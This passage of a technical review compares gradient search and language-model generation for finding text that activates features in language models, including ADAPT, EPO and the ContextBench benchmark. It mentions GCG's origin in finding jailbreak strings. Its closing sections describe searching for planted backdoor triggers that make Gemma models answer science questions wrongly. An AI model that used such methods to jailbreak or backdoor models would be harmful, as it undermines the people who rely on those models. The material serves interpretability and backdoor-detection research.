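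Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) recommends at least dozens before anyone relies on an interpretation method in practice. Testing on more corpora helps, but the choice of corpora depends on the claim. Someone explaining a chatbot's answers should test on conversations with its users, even if the label came from web text. Someone using a "deception" latent as an alarm should test the languages and formats in which a miss would be harmful, however rare they are. A label that holds on only one dataset is enough for a claim about that dataset. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, accordingly wrote new labels for the top 200 latents when they compared the outputs of different chatbots.

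A claim that a feature detects something in general needs a harder test, because a new corpus changes many properties at once. For neuron 221, one could remove the opening dates from the Wikipedia sentences and add dates to Quora questions. If the neuron responds to dates in general, its activation should fall on the edited Wikipedia sentences and rise on the edited Quora questions. If it changes only on the Wikipedia sentences, the response to dates is specific to that corpus. If it changes on neither, the dates merely occur alongside whatever the neuron responds to.

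## Gradient search over tokens, with and without a fluency penalty

Top examples change with the corpus, which gives researchers good reason to synthesize text instead. For years, though, gradient search worked poorly on language models. Newer methods keep every candidate as a string of real tokens and use gradients only to choose which tokens to try. The strings they find are often gibberish, and a common remedy is to penalize improbable text. Cardoso and colleagues tested this penalty for *ADAPT* and found that it lowered activations without making the strings noticeably easier to interpret.

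### Why text resists gradient ascent

A search can turn a green pixel red in small steps, but it can't do the same with text because there are no words between "green" and "red". It can instead make small changes to a token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. However, the earlier search on BERT's neurons showed that the result is often far from any real token.

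In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler used the Gumbel-softmax relaxation to search for inputs that strongly activate a neuron in BERT. Each search started from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the neuron, yet it often ended with a lower activation than that sentence. In one case, the word "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but the search gave it a very low weight early on. As the temperature fell, the only options left were three word fragments that didn't activate the neuron strongly.

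Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but much less to the tokens with the most similar embeddings. Gradient ascent works when small steps towards a strongly activating input raise the activation, but for a neuron this specific, they raise it only slightly.

### Swapping and appending tokens

*Greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG) avoids in-between inputs altogether. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find strings that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Researchers can also aim it at a feature's activation, although Cardoso and colleagues found that it often gets stuck there. GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for that token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix W gives the token's embedding, so the gradient of f exists for every entry in the list, including those for tokens that are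 not in the prompt. If g is the gradient of f with respect to the embedding at some position, then replacing token u with token v changes the activation by approximately

Δf ≈ g · (W[v] − W[u])

One backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every possible swap. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a ten-token prompt has about 2.6 million possible single swaps. GCG shortlists the tokens with the best estimates at each position (512 in Cardoso and colleagues' tests) and draws a few dozen swaps at random from the shortlist. It runs the model on each, keeps the best, and repeats the process from the new prompt.

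The formula assumes that f changes linearly, but swapping tokens makes a large jump in embedding space. Suppose embeddings have only one coordinate, x, and f = x(4 − x). If the current token is at x = 1, f is 3 and its slope is 2. For a token at x = 3.5, the formula predicts a gain of 5, but the activation falls by 1.25 to 1.75. For a token at x = 2, it predicts a gain of only 2, but the activation rises to 4. GCG runs the model on each candidate, so a bad estimate wastes a test but doesn't affect the activation it measures.

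Beam search needs no gradients. One version, BEAST (Sadasivan et al., 2024), keeps a set of partial prompts, samples several likely next tokens for each from the model's predictions, and keeps the extended prompts that score best. A single forward pass gives both the activation and the predictions for the next step. Because every token is sampled from the model's predictions, the search has a built-in prior toward fluent text, even without a fluency penalty.

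This method is limited because it can only add tokens at the end. Cardoso and colleagues measure a latent's activation at the last token, so each added token changes where the activation is measured. They note that for a latent that responds only to the token "foo", such a search would end up with "foo foo foo", although better words before a single "foo" might activate the latent more.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

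Thompson and colleagues developed *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization* (EPO) for features inside language models. EPO adds the fluency penalty to GCG by scoring each prompt t as f(t) − λ · H(t), where f(t) is the feature's activation on the prompt and H(t) is the prompt's mean cross-entropy. With λ = 0 and a single prompt, EPO reduces to GCG.

Two prompts that EPO found for a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B illustrate the effect of λ. Thompson and colleagues report perplexity, whose natural logarithm is the cross-entropy.

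| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" | 4.61 | 4.05 | 3.40 | 0.56 |
| "TeV. Yet our own modest on was not entirely escaped un" | 6.32 | 7.17 | 4.17 | −0.85 |

The second prompt scores higher under the weaker penalty and the first scores higher under the stronger one, with a tie at λ = (6.32 − 4.61)/(7.17 − 4.05) ≈ 0.55. The second prompt exceeds Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6 for text within the distribution. But both prompts contain "escaped" and end in "un", perhaps the start of "unscathed", so a reader would probably form the same hypothesis from either.

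The right λ depends on the size of the activations. If both activations were ten times as large, the two prompts would tie at a λ of about 5.5, and the less fluent prompt would still score higher at a λ of 1. Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for activations of about the same size as the cross-entropy, and warn that other targets need different settings or rescaling.

They also found that the best λ varies from feature to feature, so EPO keeps eight prompts at once, each selected using a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, EPO makes 32 variants of every prompt by swapping one token, then keeps the variant that scores best for each λ. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt, which helps keep the search from getting stuck. After 300 rounds, the result is a *Pareto frontier*, the set of prompts for which the search found no alternative with both a higher activation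 and a lower cross-entropy. Graham and colleagues later extended EPO with other models that rewrite the prompts or fill in parts of them.

Comparing prompts on a frontier can show more than looking at a single prompt. For a neuron in layer 27, the most fluent prompt was "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." with an activation of −0.11. Replacing the final full stop with "m" raised the activation to 2.27, while the cross-entropy rose only from 3.21 to 3.37. The two prompts differ only in their last token, so the change in activation comes from that token.

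Thompson and colleagues can also identify which tokens matter in a prompt that makes no sense as a sentence. At each position they try 32 replacement tokens and record how far the activation falls. The exact token matters if every replacement lowers the activation sharply, and it is filler if none lowers it much. Of the three neurons they examined, the one in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while those in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier context.

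Within the natural distribution, EPO's advantage over a corpus search depends on the target. For the neuron that responds to "for example", EPO prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4 produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the top examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. For random directions in Pythia-12B, the corpus search over 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO when EPO's cross-entropy was kept below 6, and EPO surpassed it only when cross-entropy was unlimited.

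The penalty also doesn't change which part of a feature's activation range the search explores. Many prompts unrelated to examples activate the "for example" neuron at levels up to 5, but EPO tends to miss them because it keeps only the prompt with the highest activation at each level of fluency.

### ADAPT

All these searches get stuck in local optima. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "for example" neuron from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a researcher who ran it once might see a clear pattern or almost nothing.

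Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to get stuck less often. It starts with three beam searches instead of random tokens. These insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as at the end, which avoids the "foo foo foo" problem. The best prompts then go through 25 rounds of swaps. In each round, ADAPT chooses with equal probability between GCG's gradient-guided swaps and swaps sampled from the model's own predictions. Sampled swaps need no backward pass, so ADAPT uses the saved computation to keep more candidate prompts.

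Prompts from different beam searches stay in separate groups. Each group keeps its two best prompts, and the remaining places in the population go to the swaps that improve most on their group's previous best. This prevents one early success from filling the population with minor variations of itself, so the search returns several independent examples of what activates the latent.

ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, but a late one. In round t its strength is

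λₜ = λ_max / (1 + e^(−s·(t − t_mid)))

where t_mid is the round in which the penalty rises fastest and s controls how suddenly it rises. Cardoso and colleagues set λ_max to 3. With s = 0.5 and t_mid = 15, for example, the penalty would be 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. The early search is then almost free to find high activations, and later rounds favour more probable versions of what it found.

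The main test covered 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. Cardoso and colleagues chose them to vary in how often they are active, how concentrated their activation is within a text and how many different tokens they respond to. To compare latents with very different activations, they used the *activation ratio*:

activation ratio = activation on the synthesized prompt / activation on the top corpus example

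A ratio above 1 means the prompt activates the latent more strongly than any example in the corpus does. The ratio depends on the size of the corpus, since a larger corpus tends to contain a stronger top example.

ADAPT had the highest mean activation ratio, or tied for the highest, in every layer. Among the other methods, GCG did best in the early layers, and beam search was slightly ahead of it in the last ones. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of latents, than EPO on 78.6 per cent and than beam search on 84.0 per cent. These win rates don't show how large the differences were, or how often the winning prompt activated a latent more strongly than the corpus text did.

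The methods tested different numbers of candidates, but this alone can't explain ADAPT's lead. Beam search considered up to 128 × 32 = 4,096 candidates at each of its ten steps and still had the lowest win rate against ADAPT. The comparison was less fair to EPO, which GCG beat on 63.2 per cent of latents. Cardoso and colleagues judged prompts by activation alone, but EPO divided its six places among fluency penalties from 0.1 to 15, while GCG used all six to maximize activation. EPO also ran for 50 rounds instead of the 300 that Thompson and colleagues used.

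ADAPT can also maximize two latents together. Simply adding the activations a and b would let the search raise one and ignore the other, so Cardoso and colleagues maximize

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Activations of 5 and 5 score 5,120, 9 and 1 score about 3,260, and 10 and 0 score only 10, although each pair adds up to 10. For one latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). Some pairs of latents could not be active together, for instance when each latent responded to a different single token.

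### How noisy the gradient estimate is

ADAPT's mixture of swaps makes sense only if the gradient is unreliable at predicting which swaps will raise the activation. Cardoso and colleagues tested whether it is on 50 latents from all six layers. They replayed GCG's best and worst searches for each latent. At every step, they tried 64 new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates and 64 from the model's predictions, and recorded which raised the activation.

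Among the gradient-guided swaps, tokens near the bottom of the shortlist raised the activation almost as often as those near the top, although the top tokens produced a disproportionately large share of the total gain. Swaps drawn from the model's predictions sometimes raised the activation even when the gradient ranked the token among the worst. Most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting.

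The gradient still has some use, because a shortlist of 1,024 tokens already contains only the 0.4 per cent of the vocabulary with the most favourable gradient estimates. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens with favourable estimates. The gradient seems to be fairly good for narrowing down the candidates but poor for ranking them, and it tends to exclude punctuation and formatting that a latent may depend on.

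The starting prompt also affects the result. On 50 latents weighted towards difficult ones, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from a prompt the model had written and three times from a string of random tokens. Searches from the model's prompt did better in 62 per cent of comparisons, although even searches from the same start typically differed in final activation by a fifth of the top corpus activation. These two starts had the best and worst average results of the six in the main test, so the comparison is weak evidence about fluent starts in general. It does agree with ADAPT's use of beam search.

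### Testing the penalty

A fluency penalty might keep the search out of dead ends and so lead to higher activations. It might also rule out prompts that produce high activations but show no pattern a person can recognize.

Cardoso and colleagues added a constant fluency penalty to GCG, with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 or 9, and ran it on the 50 difficult latents. The penalty lowered activation ratios across the whole set, and stronger penalties lowered them more. This counts against the idea that a fluency penalty smooths the search, at least when the penalty applies from the start.

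Thompson and colleagues describe a difficulty that may explain the result. If an important word consists of two tokens, a search that swaps one token at a time has to break the word before it can replace it. Suppose breaking the word raises the cross-entropy of one token in a ten-token prompt by 10, and so raises the mean by 1. The search then keeps the swap only if it raises the activation by more than λ. With λ = 0.3 a small gain is enough, but with λ = 9 the search would rarely accept the broken word. ADAPT's penalty is close to zero early on, when most such changes have to happen, so the experiment doesn't show that a late penalty is harmful.

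To test whether the penalty makes prompts easier to interpret, three raters judged prompts for 60 latents: the 50 difficult ones and ten with activation ratios above 1. For each latent they saw an explanation that the researchers had written, the top corpus examples and, in random order, one prompt each from GCG, GCG with a penalty of 1, and ADAPT. They used this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
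| 1 | No discernible pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but otherwise not interpretable |
| 3 | Pattern understandable with the examples, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | Pattern clearly present but different from the examples, for instance in another language |
| 5 | Pattern obvious and closely matching the examples |

GCG prompts received very similar ratings with and without the penalty, and the difference was not significant. ADAPT prompts were rated significantly higher than both. For GCG without a penalty, activation and rating had a correlation of 0.645, and the overwhelming majority of prompts with activation ratios above 1 were interpretable. Raters recognized the pattern despite the gibberish around it.

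In images, an unregularized search easily reaches enormous activations with uninterpretable noise. In these text experiments, it often failed to reach activations as high as those from corpus text, and the prompts with the highest activations were the clearest. One possible reason is that short prompts leave little room for many tiny effects to add up. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 hold at most about 180 bits of information, whereas an Inception input with 8-bit colour values holds about 1.2 million. If that is the reason, a fluency penalty might matter more for prompts of several hundred tokens, which Cardoso and colleagues did not test.

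### How far the ratings support the conclusion

A penalty of 1 may have been too weak to make much difference. The difficult latents came from the last three of the six layers, and activations are typically much larger in later layers. For a latent with an activation of 100, lowering the cross-entropy from 10 to 5 improves the score by only 5. Cardoso and colleagues don't report the cross-entropy of the prompts they showed raters, and they didn't show raters any prompts from the runs with penalties of 3 or 9. This penalty didn't help, but fluent prompts may still be easier to interpret than gibberish.

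ADAPT's success further complicates the conclusion. It starts from text to which the model assigns high probability, takes half its swaps from the model's predictions and applies a penalty towards the end. All three pull its prompts towards natural text, which may be why they had the best ratings. But the prompts also had higher activations, and that may fully explain the ratings. Rating prompts that ADAPT produces without the late penalty would help to separate the two explanations.

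Two of the statistics also look stronger than they are. The sample combined mostly difficult latents with ten chosen for their high activation ratios, and mixing extremes tends to raise a correlation. The reported test statistic for ADAPT's advantage, 4459.5, is larger than 60 paired comparisons can produce (at most 1,830), so the test must have counted several ratings of the same latent as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. One of the three raters was an author of the paper, although the raters agreed reasonably well (0.650 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

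The rating scale is a more basic limitation, because only prompts that match the corpus examples can get the top rating. Suppose the explanation of the "race" neuron in the image-caption network had been "horse racing", and a search had returned a clear sentence about motorcycles. The sentence would show something true that the explanation missed, but raters would probably give it a 2, or a 4 at best. The ratings measure how well a search recovers what the corpus already shows. They can't establish that a readable prompt with a different pattern is right, although synthesis would be most valuable when it finds such a prompt.

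Cardoso and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why searches on features may not need fluent prompts. A prompt can make a chatbot misbehave through many different mechanisms inside the model, whereas a search on a latent specifies exactly what must become active. A successful search guarantees that the latent is active, but not that it became active in the usual way. One of EPO's prompts for the "for example" neuron ends in "example f.ie.", and Thompson and colleagues think it exploits whatever the model uses to recognize "example" and "i.e.".

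Models represent such strings differently from ordinary text. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find prompts that make a model continue much as it would after a given natural prompt. They tested 17 open models, including Gemma 2 2B, and a small one of their own. In the two models whose training data they could examine, the optimized prompts used rarer tokens. A simple classifier could tell optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, using only a few of the model's activations at the last token. But similar classifiers did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from random strings, so the difference doesn't seem to be simply that optimized prompts are gibberish.

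These differences don't prove that the optimized prompts work by a separate mechanism. When Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero, the predictions for natural and optimized prompts changed by similar amounts in most layers. In the instruction-tuned models, the two kinds of prompt led to different predictions in the middle layers but similar ones at the end, much as visualizations and photographs become similar in the late layers of Inception V1. However, the searches targeted the model's output, and nobody has repeated the analysis with prompts that maximize a latent.

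### A larger model and a trained generator

Token-by-token search looks less effective in newer work on a much larger model. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) recorded activations of Qwen3.6-27B on web text and tried to find other text that reproduces them. They scored each attempt by the cosine similarity between its activations and the recorded ones, after subtracting the average activation from both. On 64 targets, GCG scored 0.39 and EPO 0.40, both starting from random strings of 32 tokens. The best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens scored about 0.56.

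The results from De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that swapping tokens from a random start is a poor method when the target is complex. They don't contradict ADAPT's results on Gemma, because the team did not test ADAPT, and matching a whole list of activations is harder than maximizing one latent.

The paper's own method trains a copy of the model to write text for any given direction, rewarding it when the original model's activations on the text align with that direction. The best of eight texts scored 0.81 on the same 64 targets. GCG took 82 times as much GPU time as generating 64 texts per target with this method, and EPO took 280 times as much, though the generator first had to be trained.

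The texts were also fluent, although the training reward had no fluency term. A separate language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the passages that had produced the activations. The generator started as a language model, so its prior for fluent text came from its starting point, as part of ADAPT's does. Fluency and high activation therefore need not conflict when a language model proposes the text. But every target in this test came from real text, so a fluent answer always existed, whereas the input that maximizes a latent may not be fluent.

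De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested 512 sparse autoencoder latents. For each latent, they took the best of eight texts, which activated the latent in 89 per cent of cases and exceeded its top corpus activation in about 30 per cent. The method failed for 29 per cent of latents for lists and tables, against 0.1 per cent of latents for topics. This resembles GCG's problem with formatting tokens, which its gradient undervalued.

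Another language model then wrote a description of each latent from the generated texts, and a judge used the description to predict which real passages activate the latent. The judge recognized only 38 per cent of the activating passages, compared with 71 per cent when the description came from corpus text. It also made fewer false identifications with the descriptions from generated texts, so those descriptions were accurate but too narrow. The generator tends to write similar texts for a given latent, but choosing the most varied texts instead of the most strongly activating ones did not close the gap.

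## ContextBench: gradient search compared with text written by a language model

A gibberish prompt can be enough to show what a latent responds to. Cardoso and colleagues' raters saw the pattern in many such prompts, and a fluency penalty didn't help them. Gibberish is less useful for predicting when a deployed model will misbehave, because users rarely type it. In *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) describe a model that behaves well in one context but would behave badly in a related one, and ask why researchers can't find the second context in advance. One option is to run the model on many natural inputs and look for those that activate a relevant latent. But these inputs may look very different from the original context, so researchers may need to optimize an input directly.

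Graham and colleagues built ContextBench to measure how well current methods do this. Of its 715 tasks, 205 require text that activates a given latent, 500 require an edit to a short story, and 10 involve models with planted triggers. The texts are 10 to 100 tokens long, and a result counts only if it is reasonably fluent. On the latent tasks, the researchers compare gradient search with top corpus examples and with sentences written by GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024.

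### Which latents, and which texts count as fluent

Graham and colleagues picked the latents by hand from public sparse autoencoders, 102 for Gemma 2 2B and 103 for Llama 3.1 8B, all from about the middle of each model onwards. They chose latents that vary in density, vocabulary diversity and locality. Density is the share of tokens on which a latent is active. For Gemma, they called a density below 0.1 per cent low and one above 0.5 per cent high, and they left out latents that are almost always or almost never active. Vocabulary diversity is the range of tokens that activate the latent, from a single word to many related concepts. Locality is how long a latent stays active, from single tokens to a whole paragraph, as with a latent for French text. Each property has three levels, and each of the 27 combinations has at least two latents. They also looked for "interesting" latents, so a method's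 success rate on this set may differ from its rate on a whole dictionary.

For each method and latent, ContextBench kept the highest-activating text with a mean cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes texts that repeat one word. The upper limit is generous, since a cross-entropy of 9 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 8,100 tokens (e^9) at each step. The earlier EPO prompt that ends "was not entirely escaped un" had a cross-entropy of 7.17 and would count as fluent here.

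To check the measure, five people rated 80 sentences from the story tasks, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 to 5. The rank correlation between the average rating and low cross-entropy was 0.94, but this may partly reflect differences between the methods. If the four methods' sentences fell into four separate ranges, in the same order on both measures, the correlation would be about 0.94 even if the measures were unrelated within each method, because differences between the methods would make up 15/16 of the variance in ranks. A high correlation also doesn't show that 3 and 9 are the right limits, only that people tend to prefer text with lower cross-entropy.

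### Two hybrids of search and writing

EPO changes one token at a time, so it gets stuck when an improvement requires changing several tokens together. Graham and colleagues tried two ways of making larger changes, both of which occasionally use a second language model.

Every 50 rounds in *EPO-Assist*, GPT-4o reads EPO's current prompts, ranked by activation. It writes grammatical paraphrases of the best ones, at least one close imitation of the top prompt, and some more varied sentences to test other guesses about what activates the latent. The gradient search then continues with these sentences added to the population.

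Every 15 rounds, *EPO-Inpainting* freezes the tokens where the latent is most active, along with a few random ones that help preserve the grammar, and a diffusion language model called LLaDA fills in the rest. LLaDA was trained to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas ordinary language models only predict what comes next.

A latent's activation can depend on tokens other than the one where it is strongest. For example, if a latent is active on "York" only when "New" comes before it, freezing "York" and replacing "New" destroys the activation. The search measures every candidate, so it can reject such a rewrite, but the attempt is still wasted.

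Neither hybrid takes much longer than EPO. A round of EPO takes about 1.05 seconds on one GPU, so 150 rounds take about 158 seconds. Three calls to GPT-4o at 6.8 seconds each add about 20 seconds, and ten calls to LLaDA at 0.55 seconds each add less than 6 seconds.

### Win rates on the latents

For the comparison without search, GPT-4o received a latent's description from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, and the corpus examples that most strongly activated the latent, in order of activation. It then wrote new sentences.

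Among the 102 Gemma latents only, EPO's best text within the cross-entropy band had a higher activation than GPT-4o's text on 97.3 per cent of latents, and a higher activation than the best corpus example on 95.9 per cent. GPT-4o's text had a higher activation than the corpus examples on only 17.3 per cent. The table gives average activations on the normalized scale Graham and colleagues used to compare latents.

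| Method | Latents with a text in the band | Average activation, texts in the band | Average activation, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 3.56 | 3.54 |
| EPO | 101 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| GCG | 80 | 2.11 | 2.18 |
| Top corpus examples | 99 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

More than half of GPT-4o's 612 texts fell outside the band, probably because many were too predictable, and 27 latents had no valid GPT-4o text. When all texts count, GPT-4o's average rises from 0.45 to 0.68, not far below the corpus examples, and its highest score for a single text rises from 2 to 31.6. The band, which was meant to ensure fluency, may therefore have excluded some of GPT-4o's most fluent and most strongly activating sentences. EPO still leads GPT-4o without the band, with an average of 3.33.

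EPO's lead over the corpus is much larger in ContextBench than in the tests by Thompson and colleagues and by Cardoso and colleagues, perhaps because ContextBench made high activations easier for the search to reach. It allowed 36 tokens instead of about ten, counted the highest activation on any token instead of the activation on the last one, and ran 150 rounds from each of three starting texts.

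The hybrids' improvement over EPO is less certain. EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on 60 per cent of latents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 50.5 to 69.6. EPO-Assist beat it on 57 per cent, with an interval from 47.4 to 66.3, which includes an even split. Graham and colleagues say that the hybrids balance activation and fluency better than EPO does. The averages support this, but establishing the size of the improvement would take more latents.

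Vocabulary diversity made the largest difference of the three properties. All the EPO methods reached higher normalized activations on latents with a diverse vocabulary, while GPT-4o and the corpus examples stayed low. Perhaps search can do little to raise the activation of a single-word latent once the text contains that word, whereas a latent for many related words may respond to combinations that don't appear in the corpus.

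### The latent for the number "1"

High activation is useful only if it helps explain what the latent does. One latent mostly responds to the number "1", but its Neuronpedia description was misleading, and GPT-4o's sentences activated it only weakly. EPO and both hybrids found texts that activated it strongly.

For example, suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on the token "1" and 0 on everything else, and its top examples come from a corpus full of dates, such as "1 May". Someone who reads the examples might describe it as a latent for dates. GPT-4o could then write a fluent sentence about a treaty signed "in the spring", which fits the description but doesn't activate the latent. Gradient search doesn't use the description, so a mistake in it doesn't affect the result. Once the search has found "1", two natural inputs are enough to test whether the latent responds to that token rather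 than to dates. "There is 1 apple left" should activate the latent, and "2 May" should not.

In another case, the corpus suggested too narrow a description of a latent. The latent's top examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but the EPO methods got higher activations with text that mentioned famous people from the past. Testing ordinary sentences about both groups would show whether the latent responds to fame in general.

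Graham and colleagues selected these two cases as illustrations and don't report how often search corrects a description. The case of the "1" latent doesn't show that a language model is bad at this kind of work, because GPT-4o got no feedback in the benchmark on how strongly its sentences activated the latent. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o saw measured activations instead of the published description, and the combined method did well, but the gradient steps may explain most of that result. Giving GPT-4o the measurements without gradient search would have shown how much the measurements help on their own.

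### Newer language models

Later work gives language models such measurements. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on models such as Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5. The agents wrote texts, read the activations and looked for the latent that best matched a given concept. The latents they chose distinguished texts about the concept from other texts almost as well as those chosen by experts (92.9 for the best agent, against 98.9), although the agents often misread their measurements. The study didn't include a gradient method, so its results can't show whether a 2026 model would have matched EPO.

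The most direct newer comparison comes from De Schamphelaere and colleagues, whose trained text generator matched recorded activations far better than EPO did. The generator failed on some latents, but an ordinary language model that had read corpus examples could write text that activated them. The method GPT-4o used in ContextBench is therefore still useful, at least where the corpus examples show the right pattern.

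De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested whether generated texts lead to the right conclusion when the answer is known. For each of 334 concepts, they computed a direction to represent the concept by subtracting the average activations of 48 texts that don't express it from those of 48 texts that do. GPT-5.6 Sol then read eight texts that activate the direction and chose the concept from ten candidates. It was right for 95.8 per cent of directions with texts from the generator, 61.4 per cent with texts from a search of 10 million corpus tokens, and 99.4 per cent with new texts labelled with the concept.

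Earlier, texts from the same generator led to overly narrow descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents. The two results are compatible, because a narrow set of examples can be enough to pick one concept out of ten without covering everything that activates the direction.

### Why EPO beats GCG here and loses to it elsewhere

On ContextBench, EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent of the latents for which both produced a text within the band. GCG did better in Cardoso and colleagues' test, which scored activation alone. The obvious explanation is that GCG has no fluency penalty, so the band excludes many of its texts. Only 124 of GCG's 306 texts fell within the band, and for 22 latents none did.

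That is only part of the explanation, because EPO also has the higher average on ContextBench when all texts count (3.33 against 2.18). The two studies also divided the search effort differently. Graham and colleagues ran GCG as a version of EPO that keeps one prompt instead of eight, so it tried far fewer candidates. In Cardoso and colleagues' test, both methods kept six prompts. GCG improved each one independently, while EPO's competed in one population and soon became minor variations of each other.

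Another ContextBench result supports this explanation. When Graham and colleagues changed the target from the highest activation on any token to the average over the whole text, GCG beat EPO on 68.4 per cent of latents, even within the band. The method with more texts to choose from did better in both tests. GCG had 2,391 texts in total and EPO had 1,196 in this test, while EPO had 838 and GCG had 306 in the main test. The change of target may matter too, but neither study shows that a fluency penalty by itself helps or hinders a search for high activations. A fair test would give both methods the same number of independent starts and candidates, then compare their best texts with and without the band.

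### "Rash" and "shingles"

The story tasks have a target that a language model can understand without seeing inside the network. Each story has one sentence that the method may rewrite, and the aim is to change which word the model predicts at the end. In one story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, a sentence describes the politician's preparation, and economic experts then find the plan to be "sound" or "rash". The method has to rewrite the middle sentence so as to increase

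J = ℓ(rash) − ℓ(sound)

where ℓ is the score that the model gives a word before it turns the scores into probabilities. A person might write that the politician had ignored all advice. EPO's solution was "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles is a disease that causes a rash, so the sentence makes the word more likely in its medical sense.

J does not distinguish the two senses of "rash", because the model has a single score for the word. The result therefore counts as a success by the formula, although the story no longer makes sense. It shows that words about illness raise the score for "rash" even in a sentence about economists. But the purpose of the task was to find what makes the model predict that a plan is reckless, and the result shows little about that.

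Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories for such unintended solutions. The most common was putting the target word into the rewritten sentence, which both EPO and GCG did in 8 of the 20, and EPO-Assist in 2. EPO used a second meaning once. In another solution, EPO added "however" to the end of a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, and the model's prediction changed from "secure" to "vulnerable". A filter can easily exclude the target word, but the search might then use a close synonym or a word that often comes before it. Cross-entropy can't catch all of these cases, since "however" is an ordinary word.

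GPT-4o did best on the stories. Within the band, it produced a larger change than EPO in 87.5 per cent of them and than EPO-Assist in 83.3 per cent, although it had lost to both on nearly every latent. GPT-4o was given the target word and could use ordinary knowledge of language to write a sentence that leads to it. The helper in EPO-Assist was not given the word and worked from EPO's candidates. Still, EPO-Assist beat EPO in 68.8 per cent of stories.

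A stronger helper was not always better by this measure. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the helper, the average cross-entropy fell from 8.46 to 5.38 and the average change in prediction from 2.18 to 1.71. But more of the sentences were within the band, so this version won 60 per cent of the comparisons there.

### Recovering planted triggers

For most latents, nobody knows the correct description, so a text with a high activation can't show whether the description it suggests is right. When researchers plant a trigger in a model, they know what a search should find. Graham and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2 to answer science questions wrongly whenever a certain phrase was present and normally otherwise. The search started from a neutral greeting and changed it to make a wrong answer more likely than the right one.

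When the trigger was a single token, 5.1 per cent of EPO's results contained it, compared with 2.5 per cent of GCG's. These figures come from random samples of 50 results per method, so the difference may be only a few results. Both rates are far above chance, since ten random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary would include a given token about 0.004 per cent of the time. If separate searches succeed independently, 50 EPO searches would have a 93 per cent chance of finding the trigger at least once (1 − 0.949^50), though the investigator would still have to recognize it among the other tokens.

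Neither method ever recovered a trigger of two or three tokens, although the scoring gave credit for parts of the phrase. Graham and colleagues suggest that the search gets no signal until the whole phrase is present. Let a and b be 1 if the first and second tokens of a trigger are in place and 0 otherwise, and let the preference for a wrong answer be

s = s₀ + c · a · b

The slope with respect to a is c·b, which is zero while b is missing, and the slope with respect to b is zero while a is missing. Adding either token alone changes nothing, so the search does not favor keeping it. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has about 66 billion ordered pairs, too many to try. A real model might respond weakly to half a phrase, but training on ordinary prefixes as well as triggered ones discouraged this.

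EPO's texts often made the model answer wrongly without the trigger. Some added another question, which the model answered instead, and others gave it a different task, such as naming the letters of the alphabet. A text about Japanese women also led to wrong answers for no apparent reason. Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, since they consider it easy to check that a context produces bad behaviour but harder to define which contexts reveal a tendency of the model and which merely manipulate it. One suggestion in the discussion below their post is to ask whether the model would get into such a state under inputs not designed to cause it, which amounts to asking about the natural distribution.

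A model also does not always learn the intended trigger. Another model, trained by other researchers, outputs a fixed phrase when it reads news headlines from July 2023 or later. EPO's texts scored only 1.08 out of 10 for resembling such headlines. But many contained words connected with the war in Ukraine, and the word "Ukraine" alone sometimes produced the phrase. EPO also used "Omicron", the name of a Covid variant, which was not in the model's trigger examples. The model had apparently learned to respond to recent names and topics, so a method can score low on recovering the intended trigger and still find something true about the model.

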